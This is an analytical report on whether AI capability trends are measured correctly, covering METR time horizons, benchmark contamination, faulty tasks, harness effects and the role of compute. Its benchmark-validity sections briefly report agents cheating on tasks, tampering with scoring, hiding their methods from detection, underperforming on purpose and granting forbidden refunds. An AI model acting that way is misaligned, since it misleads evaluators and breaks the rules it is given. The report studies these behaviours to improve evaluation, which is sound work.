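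The growth rate could also be underestimated. METR discards failed human attempts, even though someone who gives up after ten hours would have needed more than ten to finish the task. Kwa notes that counting such attempts would raise the measured task lengths. If people fail long tasks more often than short ones, which seems likely, the current method understates the lengths of the longest tasks the most and makes growth look too slow.

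METR also found that its curve fitting had misapplied regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values in a statistical fit. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. Even if it affected only the newest model, it would raise a doubling time of 88.6 days, estimated from two years of data, to about 92 days. 4o4-ai's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a summary of METR's note, adds that reasonable alternative statistical models mostly give results within the published intervals, and that the choice of tasks matters more.

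The lack of hard tasks is a bigger problem for current models. With the larger suite, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon, but weeks later the upper limit for Opus 4.6 was more than five times its estimate. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded suite as nearly saturated, which explains its later warning about horizons above 16 hours.

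Kinniment and colleagues address this ceiling in METR's November update, stating in the title that capabilities are "getting harder to measure" as they improve. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task frontier models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months (110 days).

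A rough calculation supports a rate of this order. On the January suite, o3 had a horizon of 121 minutes. Reaching 40 hours by September 2026, when Astra came out, took 4.3 doublings in 505 days, or one every 117 days. At the original paper's doubling time of 207 days, the longest horizon would have been only about 11 hours. The comparison mixes two task collections, and Newsroom America describes the lengths of the added tasks as estimates, so the shortage of human completion times probably remains. Even so, recent results on METR's tasks no longer fit a doubling time of seven months. They fit one of three to four and a half months, but the evidence can't narrow that range much.

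### Does every doubling mean the same thing?

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. The statisticians Drew Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve f, called a spline, which can bend but never go down:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here p is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t, α is the model's ability, and β is a constant. All 26 models share the same f, so f converts human time into difficulty for AI in general.

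The second version uses item-response theory, a statistical method behind many school tests that estimates the test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together. Each task gets its own difficulty, which may lie above or below the curve, and tasks from the same family share part of their deviation from it. This version also accounts for how repeated runs tend to agree. When a model attempted the same task several times, the results were unanimous in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

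They compared the versions by fitting each one to four-fifths of the task families and predicting the results on the rest. Both new versions beat the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of between 2 and 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era. For most individual models the difference was within the margin of error, so the evidence for the new versions depends on the pooled result.

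The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, although they are 3.9 doublings apart. A model with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly better than one with a 4-minute horizon on tasks of every length. Equal distances on METR's chart therefore don't always represent equal gains.

This undermines the trend less than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's ability α directly, rescaled to fit the chart. The result nearly coincides with METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996) and matches them better than the horizons from their own improved fit. METR's line thus closely tracks ability on this set of tasks, but its labels in minutes are misleading in the flat stretch. The match is partly luck, since it would not have held if the curve had bent more strongly.

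Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential growth itself. Their models don't use release dates, so the fitting didn't produce the steady rise over time. They also assume, without testing, that the tasks resemble real ones and that the human times are sound.

Their result matters more for the future, because nobody knows how difficulty rises with task length beyond about a day. Suppose ability keeps rising at a pace that has doubled the horizon every four months. If each doubling of task length above 16 hours adds twice as much difficulty as a doubling below it, the horizon will take eight months to double in that range. If difficulty barely rises with length there, the horizon will grow quickly even if the models improve only a little.

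### Longer tasks and higher reliability

A 50% success rate is too low for much practical work, so forecasters also want to know how success falls as tasks get longer. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for every minute a task would take a human. Its success rate would then have a half-life. An agent with a 12-hour horizon would complete half of 12-hour tasks, a quarter of 24-hour tasks and an eighth of 36-hour tasks.

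The hazard is an agent's risk of failing at a given moment if it has not failed so far. Later analyses found that success rates fall more slowly as tasks get longer than a constant hazard implies. Ord concluded in 2026 that the hazard "systematically" declines as a task goes on.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success curves can't establish that the hazard declines within a task, because they compare different tasks. In a hypothetical set, half the tasks have a half-life of one hour and half have one of 16 hours, and the hazard is constant within every task. Overall success is 73% on one-hour tasks, so a single constant hazard would predict 53% at two hours and 28% at four. The actual rates are 58% and 45%. The hazard seems to decline because most of the successes on longer tasks come from the easier kind.

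Zhao proves a general version of this. In METR's formula, any curve with β of 1 or less could come from tasks with falling, constant or rising hazards, except that β of exactly 1 rules out the falling kind that Zhao models. A curve has β of 1 or less if its 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. METR's 80% horizons are generally that short, so its curves don't show whether hazards fall, stay constant or rise.

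Repeated runs of the same task give more information about how the hazard changes within a task. With a constant hazard, succeeding twice on a one-hour task is exactly as hard as succeeding once on a two-hour task. The two-hour task is harder if the hazard rises within a task and easier if it falls. Zhao applied this comparison to METR's data and found no clear sign of a falling hazard in any model. For five leading models in the older data, the results suggested a rising hazard. In the newer data, this finding disappeared when he used only tasks with measured human times.

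The evidence for a rising hazard is therefore tentative. It depends on the assumption that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer task, which cannot be tested with METR's data. The difficulty of tasks may instead grow faster than the time people need for them. Zhao also discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation and wrote the code, although he checked the proofs and results himself.

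Forecasts are most uncertain when a project is a longer version of a task an agent can already do. If the agent succeeds half the time on the original task and the project is twice as long, a constant hazard implies 25% success. In Zhao's model, a mildly falling hazard (shape 0.8) gives 30% and a strongly rising one (shape 2) gives 6%. All three hazard patterns are compatible with the same success curve across tasks.

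A related problem arises at higher reliability levels, because curves that agree at 50% can disagree at other levels. The table compares two such curves for an agent with a 12-hour horizon.

| Quantity | Constant hazard, same in every task | METR's formula with β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 3.9 hours | 2.1 hours |
| 99% horizon | 10 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Success on a 120-hour task | 0.1% | 14% |

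Researchers can use data to distinguish between the curves near the middle, but hardly at the ends. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. Even the 80% horizon is disputed. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, allows tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty, which changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. In a reply to Moss, a statistician who works with METR agreed with his approach to these horizons.

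### Do capability scales have meaningful intervals?

A more basic objection is that equal distances on the vertical axis of all these charts may not represent equal gains in ability. Anyone who says that progress has sped up, or that a release was a big leap, assumes that they do. On an exam, for example, going from 90 to 100 can take far more learning than going from 40 to 50, even though the marks put the students in the right order.

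The step from Claude Opus 4.5, at about five hours, to Opus 4.6, at about 12, is larger in hours than all previous progress combined, but it is 1.3 of the roughly 14 doublings since GPT-2. The time people need to complete a task may grow exponentially as tasks become harder for them, in which case a steady rise in the models' ability would produce an exponential curve in hours.

The ECI doesn't settle the matter, because its units depend on assuming that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped function of ability. It may also share a distortion with the time horizon. Around 2024, new benchmarks put more weight on multi-step reasoning and separated strong models more sharply. METR's collection changes in a similar way between its tasks of a few seconds and its longer ones. Steady progress could then look like acceleration on both measures, so their agreement is weaker evidence of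 acceleration than it appears.

The best reply is that many forecasts don't need a scale of ability. For example, an employer may want to know when models will complete half of the month-long tasks in some collection. That date is the same whether the chart shows hours, doublings or ranks. An hour of human work also has a meaning and a price outside the chart. This reply applies to claims about when models will pass a threshold, but not to claims that one model is "twice as capable" as another.

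Comparisons of speed are harder to defend. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress nearly doubled is measured in points on an index, so it depends on later points representing as much progress as earlier ones. The estimate is also imprecise. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi gives its interval as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate and notes that the acceleration is much clearer when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Analysts could test how much such a result depends on the scale by refitting the index with other S-shaped functions, or by using only benchmarks older than the models they score.

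Threshold dates also depend on the scale on which a forecaster draws the straight line. METR found that exponential growth fitted the horizons of models up to March 2025 much better than either a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, whose growth rate keeps rising. Moss argues that we can't use the data to tell such trajectories apart, and the difference matters for long forecasts. Kwa cites a forecasting model from the group AI Futures, in which changing only the assumed departure from exponential growth can move the arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

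## Can scores rise without capability rising?

Scores reflect errors in the test as well as capability, so even a precisely measured growth rate in scores may not match the growth in capability. As with errors in the human completion times behind METR's time horizons, a constant error shifts only the level of the scores, while an error that differs between older and newer models makes progress look faster or slower than it is.

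### Test questions in the training data

Contamination means that a model's training data include a benchmark's questions or answers. *CoEval* (2026) describes an extreme case in which researchers trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to memorise 200 published science questions. It then answered all of them correctly, while the stronger GPT-4o mini scored 84.5%. On 100 new questions of the same kind, the small model scored 74% and GPT-4o mini scored 81%.

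Before this training, the small model scored about 10 points higher on the published questions than on the new ones. Afterwards the gap was 26 points, and the researchers attribute the 16-point increase to memorisation. The model also learned something that carried over to the new questions, where its score rose from 53% to 74%.

Contamination can distort the growth rate of scores as well as their level, because models trained after a benchmark's release may have seen its questions, while earlier models cannot have. *M-GATE* (2026) warns that the risk compounds as a benchmark ages.

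The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from public code repositories. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes using GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every problem. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

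Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points. The best score on the benchmark had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, so contamination could explain the whole rise. The audit doesn't establish that it did, because all three models date from late 2025 and OpenAI did not ask older models the same questions. OpenAI's claim that gains "increasingly" reflect exposure to the benchmark is plausible, but it needs a comparison across model generations.

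### Training on tasks of the same kind

A developer can exclude every test question from a model's training and still train it on thousands of similar tasks. If a program can grade a task, developers can use it for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries repeatedly and training strengthens whatever earned a good grade. In his January note for METR, Kwa concludes that evaluators would have to make gradable tasks more realistic than the developers' own training tasks to avoid any overstatement of real-world performance. He considers this hard.

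Scores can rise without capability rising even when no one intends to game the test. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of construct validity in language-model benchmarks, points out that when many people work to improve results on a popular benchmark, the techniques they develop end up suited to that benchmark.

The resulting gains are real for tasks of that kind, but it is a mistake to describe them as gains in something broader, such as "software engineering ability". Keeping the test questions private doesn't prevent these gains, because the model has still trained on questions of the same type. Such training raises scores on gradable tasks. Developers have used much more of it since 2024, so it has probably also steepened recent trends on those tasks, by an unknown amount.

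### Faulty questions

Faulty questions often make models look worse than they are. In the same audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI selected 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the description left open. One test, for example, required a specific function name that was not in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that were not in the description.

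The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which were ones that models often failed. It amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16.4%. If no model could pass any of those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the record was already 80.9%. Much of the apparent slowdown could therefore come from the benchmark.

The next table shows how such a cap distorts a trend, using three invented models on a benchmark where 16.4% of the problems are impossible.

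| Model | Success on sound problems | Benchmark score | Failure rate on sound problems | Failure rate on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 41.8% | 50% | 58.2% |
| Second | 90% | 75.2% | 10% | 24.8% |
| Third | 98% | 81.9% | 2% | 18.1% |

From the second model to the third, failures on sound problems fall by 80%, but failures on the whole benchmark fall by only 27%. In log-odds, the unit used in S-shaped curves like the ECI's, the true gain is 1.69 and the measured gain is 0.40. The difference is much smaller from the first model to the second, where the true gain is 2.20 and the measured gain is 1.44. A constant share of faulty problems can therefore change the shape of a trend, because the cap hides more of the true gain as models approach it.

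OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after frontier models' scores on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A review by AI agents and researchers had found 200 of the 731 public tasks (27.4%) broken, while engineers working in groups of five had counted 249 (34.1%). Some of these tasks had tests that rejected correct work, and others had incomplete tests that unfinished work could pass.

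The engineers judged 65.9% of the tasks to be sound. If they are right, a score of 80.3% includes at least 14 points from broken tasks, so the faults inflate the score as well as capping it. But the faults can't explain all of the progress, because going from failing every broken task to passing every one would add only 34 points, and the score rose by 57. The other 23 points would mean that success on sound tasks rose by about 35 percentage points.

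In mathematics, Epoch AI found a similar problem with FrontierMath, a set of very hard and mostly unpublished problems. When it released the set, Epoch AI estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty. A later analysis treated 10% as faulty and classed 70% as within reach of the models of the time and the remaining 20% as probably out of reach. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. That is roughly the 10% and the 20% combined, so errors could explain why most of the 20% had seemed out of reach.

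Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that on 12 June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set, leaving 338. Scores rose and the models' rankings stayed broadly similar, according to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, from the AI news digest backlist. A chart that joins old scores to new ones would therefore show a jump caused by the correction rather than by any gain in capability. Epoch reduced this risk by scoring a selection of earlier models on the corrected set.

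### Solutions that break the rules

Agents sometimes raise their scores by breaking a task's rules instead of solving it. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested on the same kind of harness. It calculated three time horizons, one for each way of scoring the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
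|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest. That gap equals about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months, and it depends entirely on a scoring rule. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

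Counting a cheating attempt as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as a failure assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, which will sometimes be wrong. Excluding such attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

If newer models cheat more often, all three rules affect the measured growth rate, and METR's standard rule tends to understate recent progress. Undetected cheating has the opposite effect. METR looks for cheating with keyword searches, language models and human reviewers, but a model that gets better at hiding its methods would still make the trend look steeper. METR also thinks cheating rates depend on the prompts and task wording, so a change to either could alter the trend.

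METR nevertheless judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. It based this on benchmark results supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a sensible way to make a safety judgment under uncertainty, but because the assessment relied partly on the trend, it isn't independent evidence that the trend continued.

### Changes in the harness or the budget

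The largest well-documented harness effect is on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple-looking games in which a model must work out the rules and the goal by itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for one model under two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

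| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Commentators widely compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the newer model's best score was 55 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The other 37 points of the gap came mostly from changing the harness and slightly from the choice of reasoning effort.

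GPT-5.6 Sol's score also depended on its harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI let the model retain its reasoning and condense long conversations. OpenAI argues that evaluators should use these settings because its products do. ARC Prize wants a common minimal interface for comparing models from different companies, and now reports both results.

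Either harness can measure a trend, but switching partway through adds a jump in scores. Using the same harness throughout avoids the jump, but the measured growth rate may still be inaccurate. If developers increasingly train models to rely on retained reasoning, a harness that discards it will lower newer models' scores more than older models' scores. On the Provider Adapter harness, Astra's scores are all so close to 100% that further progress would hardly show.

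Scores also depend on the amount of computation per attempt. On the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. If later models also reason for longer, the trend in scores reflects both better models and more computation per attempt.

METR chooses a suitable harness for each model after trials on a small set of tasks, and checks whether the model had enough computation to finish. This is a good way to measure what the best available systems can do, but it also means that the growth rate METR reports comes partly from better harnesses rather than from the models alone.

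### Choosing tasks that will soon fall

Kwa writes that METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. They do this because a test that every model fails for a decade can't measure progress in that time. But this leaves out tasks that developers expect models to keep failing for longer, so success rates on the chosen tasks will tend to rise faster than success rates on all tasks of the same length.

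The measured level is also too high whenever a collection's long tasks happen to be easy for models. METR tries to make its tasks equally fair to people and models, but Kwa accepts that selection bias may remain. The size of any remaining bias is unknown, but researchers could measure it by drawing tasks at random from records of real work and comparing the growth rates on the two sets of tasks.

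Some benchmark developers may also discard tasks that current models solve, which can make scores rise later without any gain in capability. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 1,000 candidate tasks. The developer runs it once on each and keeps the 500 or so that it fails. The model's recorded score on the finished benchmark is zero, but a second run of the same model would score about 50%. This is the statistical regression that Campbell and Stanley warned about. The effect is smaller when repeated runs mostly agree, as they do on METR's tasks. Rerunning the old model on the finished benchmark removes it.

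### What agents' logs reveal

A final score doesn't distinguish a sound solution from a lucky or dishonest one. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (May 2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that evaluators should read the logs, which record an agent's instructions, reasoning, actions and results. They read hundreds of public logs from prominent benchmarks and leaderboards, grouped the problems they found, and checked these groups against reports from METR, Apollo Research and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies.

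Kirgis and colleagues use "internal validity" for the step from a score to a capability (construct validity in this report) and "external validity" for the step from capability to real-world usefulness. The table lists the main threats they found to each, with the size of the effect where they give one.

| Threat | Step affected | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up answers, taking shortcuts, tampering with the scoring | Score to capability | Score too high, no size given |
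| Missing or faulty tools | Score to capability | Tool errors in more than half of the failed tasks in some evaluations; installing missing software raised one cybersecurity score by 10% |
| Scoring errors | Score to capability | Scores too low by 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HCAST and 17% for Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench |
| Refusals and deliberate underperformance | Score to capability | Score too low, no size given |
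| Limits on computation | Capability to usefulness | Success in a cybersecurity evaluation kept rising with the logarithm of computation, up to 50 million tokens (the word fragments a model processes) |
| Recurring obstacles, such as pop-ups on websites | Capability to usefulness | No size given |

Kirgis and colleagues also cite METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the code that passes SWE-bench's tests.

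In every case where the table gives the size of an error in the score itself, the score was too low. This is partly because evaluators can fix a bug and measure the difference, while the gain from undetected cheating is hard to estimate. Still, these cases are evidence against the assumption that benchmark errors always inflate scores. Such errors can also make growth look slower than it is. A scoring bug on a hard task doesn't lower an older model's score if the model would have failed anyway, so bugs that stay in a benchmark tend to lower the newest models' scores most.

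Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent has to help a simulated customer while following an airline's rules. Nine tasks had answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Across 13 agents, the average chance of succeeding in all of five attempts at a task was 20.8% on the full set and 40.0% without the faulty tasks.

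These averages imply that agents scored only 1.6% on the faulty tasks, so the faults capped benchmark scores at little more than 50%. The low score is partly due to the selection method, because the search began with tasks that almost every agent failed. Judgments about which tasks are faulty also vary. Of the 24 tasks that a team at Amazon had flagged, 20 were on Kirgis and colleagues' list and four were not.

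Models with similar corrected scores can still differ in ways that matter in use. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored similarly, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often on tasks where the customer pressed for a forbidden refund or upgrade.

### Do new and private questions show the same progress?

Two tests from 2026 mostly contradict the idea that contamination produced the bulk of the measured progress. If it had, models should do much worse on questions they could not have seen, and the apparent leaders should fall in the rankings.

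*GIM* (2026) presents a benchmark with public and private questions. The researchers estimated the ability of 47 model configurations separately on each part, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of about 0.97. That correlation alone is weak evidence about growth rates, because it could be perfect even if contamination stretched every difference between models by 30%. But the estimates were also nearly equal in size from the weakest configurations to the strongest, which leaves little room for such stretching. The main weakness is that the benchmark is new, so the models may not have had a chance to train on its public questions.

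*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) tests widely used benchmarks instead. The researchers compared the models' usual rankings with their rankings on paraphrased questions, which control for contamination, and found a correlation of 0.997. The correlation was 0.972 with a second set of synthetic questions. Their method also detected contamination when they deliberately trained models on test questions, so it would probably have detected large differences in contamination between the public models. It can't detect contamination that inflates every model's score equally, but that would raise the scores without changing the rankings.

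Together, these results are good evidence that newer models are more capable. They are weaker evidence about how fast models improve, because the gaps between models' scores can grow without changing their ranking. To test the growth rate directly, researchers could write questions after the newest model's training ended, give them to several generations of models, and compare the gains with those on the public benchmark.

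## Is scaling the cause of the trend?

Newer models are more capable than older ones, and developers have trained them with far more compute. The most common explanation of AI capability trends is that capability rose because training compute rose. If compute explains the whole trend, keeping training compute at its 2019 level would have left today's best models about as capable as those of 2019.

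The effect of compute on capabilities depends on which change in compute one imagines. If one developer gets ten times more compute for a single training run and changes nothing else, the resulting gain is the direct effect. If the whole industry has less compute for several years, including for experiments with new methods, models lose both the direct gain and the benefit of any methods that researchers fail to find as a result. This total effect may be much larger. A developer can use the direct effect to plan its next model, but predicting how a chip shortage would change the trend requires the total effect.

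### Why a trend line can't show the cause

Suppose that a model's score S depends on its training compute C and on the date t:

S = a·log C + b·t

With logarithms to base 10, a is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds, and b is the yearly gain from everything else. If compute grows at a steady rate, then log C = g·t, counting from the start of the series. Substituting this into the first equation gives:

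S = (a·g + b)·t

A chart of scores against release dates has only one slope, a·g + b, where g is the yearly growth in log training compute, a is the score gain per unit of log compute, and b is the yearly gain from everything else. Infinitely many pairs of a and b produce the same slope, so the chart can't show how much of the trend is due to scaling. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Collecting more models doesn't solve it if their log compute rises with release date along the same line.

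The next table uses round numbers to illustrate the problem, and they are not estimates of compute's effect. In it, the ECI rises by 14 points a year and training compute grows fivefold a year, both close to recent rates. If compute explains the whole rise, a tenfold increase in compute must add 20 points, since log₁₀ 5 is about 0.7 and 14 divided by 0.7 is 20.

| Assumption | Gain from ten times more compute | Yearly gain from everything else | Yearly trend, compute growing 5x | Yearly trend, compute growing 2.2x |
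|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute explains everything | 20 points | 0 | 14 points | 7 points |
| Compute explains half | 10 points | 7 points | 14 points | 10 points |
| Compute explains nothing | 0 | 14 points | 14 points | 14 points |

All three assumptions fit the past equally well and give different forecasts only if compute growth changes. If it slows from 5x to 2.2x a year, the trend in the first row halves, because 2.2 is roughly the square root of 5, while the trend in the last row stays the same.

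Real models don't follow the compute trend perfectly, so in principle a regression can estimate a and b separately, but the estimates will be imprecise. If log compute and release date have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of a is about 3.2 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. More data can reduce that error, but the estimate may also be biased, because a model that used an unusually large amount of compute for its release date probably came from a rich developer, which may also have had better engineers and data.

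The term b·t also combines several causes. While developers were adding compute, they improved their algorithms, selected better data, expanded post-training (further training, such as reinforcement learning, after a model has learned from general text) and let models use more compute per answer. Even with a perfect estimate of a, a forecaster would not know which of these produced the rest of the trend, or how long each can continue. Outsiders often can't separate them even for recent models. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) found it unclear whether continuing gains from initial training came from better algorithms or data, or from larger training runs.

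### How researchers try to isolate compute

The most direct method is a controlled scaling run, in which researchers train several models with the same algorithms and data sources but different amounts of compute, then compare the results. Because the researchers set the compute themselves, differences in the results reflect its direct effect. But training many frontier models for an experiment would be too expensive, so the models are small.

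*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) argues that every cheaper substitute for the ideal experiment depends on an extra assumption. It applies the four kinds of validity from Shadish and colleagues to such studies. Small controlled runs have good internal validity, but they can't confirm on their own that the effect is the same, or changes predictably, at larger scales, so researchers have to assume it.

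Regressions across published models use models of realistic size that other people paid to train, but nobody assigned compute to those models at random. To interpret the results causally, analysts have to assume exchangeability, meaning that the models given more compute would have scored the same as the others if all had received the same amount. König and colleagues stress that this assumption can't be tested with data on published models. A test would require knowing, for example, how a 2023 model would have scored with 2026 levels of compute.

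Their main example of a violation is calendar time, a confounder that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. Newer model families need less compute to reach a given benchmark score. Better architectures might explain this, but over the same period developers also chose training data that increasingly resembled benchmark tasks. Compute has the same problem, because it grew while architectures and training data were changing.

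Adjusting for release date would help only if models released at about the same time used very different amounts of compute. Models in general do, but compute varies much less among the few at the frontier.

König and colleagues describe two further problems that affect estimates of compute's effect. The first is selection bias. Some developers test many variants of a model privately and publish only the best score, which makes their methods look better than they are. The second is interference, which occurs when the treatment of one model changes the results of another. Distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs, is a likely example. The compute used for the larger model raises the small model's score, but a dataset may record only the small model's training run.

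Confounding is hard to correct because analysts can adjust only for confounders they have measured, and developers rarely disclose their training data. König and colleagues describe a study by Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt that instead gave models extra training on task-relevant data before comparing them. The study found that differences in task-relevant training were an important reason why newer models seemed to use compute more efficiently. However, this method measures how well a model adapts after extra training rather than how capable it already is. König and colleagues also recommend checking small-scale findings at larger scales and combining designs that have different weaknesses.

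Comparing models within a family is a useful compromise. Meta, for example, released Llama 3.1 in three sizes trained with similar methods, so release date can't explain why the largest did best. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compares sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Whitfill and colleagues measured the Llama models' time horizons on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' horizons from benchmark scores.

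Multiplying training compute by ten multiplied the time horizon by about 2.8. With a separate starting level for each model family and benchmark, and an adjustment for how efficiently each model's training divided compute between model size and training data, a single slope explained 95% of the remaining variation. This is fairly good evidence that compute has a direct effect across about four orders of magnitude. But it comes from only two families, and the gains levelled off somewhat at the largest sizes.

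### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that produce the same performance from less compute. Analysts usually estimate it by subtracting the contribution of compute from the total improvement in performance. If they overestimate the contribution of compute, they therefore underestimate algorithmic progress, and vice versa. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the remainder to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that capital and labour don't explain.

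*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known historical estimate. Using data from hundreds of language models, it estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that this amounts to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023.

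Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed how such a regression can go wrong. A simplified version that considers only the amount of training data is:

ln L = constant − β·ln D − β_year·t − β·ε

L is the model's error in predicting text, D is the amount of training data, and t is the year. β is the effect of more data, and β_year/β is the yearly rate of algorithmic progress. ε is a developer's algorithmic advantage over others at the same date, which analysts leave out because they can't observe it.

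Leaving out ε causes no bias if it is unrelated to the amount of data. But developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their algorithms work. If those with better algorithms use more data, the regression overstates β and understates algorithmic progress. The bias reverses if they use less data because that is enough to build a leading model. In Whitfill's simulations, the regression estimated true algorithmic progress of 45% a year as 16.5% when the correlation between data and ε was 0.5, and as 93% when it was −0.5.

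Some evidence supports the second kind of bias. Controlled experiments give a β of about 0.37, while the 2024 regression found about 0.04. Taken at face value, the difference means that the regression overstated the rate of progress about ninefold. Whitfill calls this a "first-pass" estimate, since the results could differ for many other reasons, and the 2024 paper attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its data. The full correction is probably too large, because a rate nine times lower would turn the 22,000-fold gain into a threefold one, and Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of about eightfold even in small experiments.

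Estimates from late 2025 also vary widely. In the paper that introduced the method behind the ECI, Ho and colleagues estimated the value of compute in several ways. Their frontier capability scores rose by 0.55 units a year. The last column of the table is a rough calculation of how much of the trend would remain if training compute stopped growing and other progress continued unchanged.

| Source | How the value of compute was estimated | Efficiency gain per year | Range | Trend remaining |
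|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | All models together, ignoring date | 2.7x | 1.1x to 6.5x | 38% |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Within Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 | 3.5x | 1.9x to 37x | 47% |
| Ho and colleagues | Within three Llama families | 6x | 1x to 50x | 54% |
| Ho and colleagues | Regression on compute and date | 20x | 7x to 40x | 67% |

The estimates in the first row are probably too low because analysts who ignore date credit compute with gains from the better algorithms that newer, larger models also use. The regression in the last row includes date, but Ho and colleagues warn that compute and algorithmic improvements are too closely correlated to separate reliably. They prefer the within-family result, even though it ranges from 4x for Llama 2 to 20x for Llama 3.1. They can't explain why Llama 3.1 differs.

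The estimates disagree less than these yearly multipliers suggest. In the notation of the first equation, the efficiency gain is 10^(b/a), so a small change in a can have a large effect. Suppose again that compute grows fivefold a year. If factors other than compute account for half of the trend, the efficiency gain is also 5x a year. If they account for two thirds, it is 25x, and if three quarters, 125x. The central estimates in the table differ by a factor of seven, but they all imply that between about a third and two thirds of the trend would continue without growth in compute. The full ranges are much wider. For the within-family method, Ho and colleagues' range of 0.1 to 0.5 units a year corresponds to roughly 20% to 90% of the trend.

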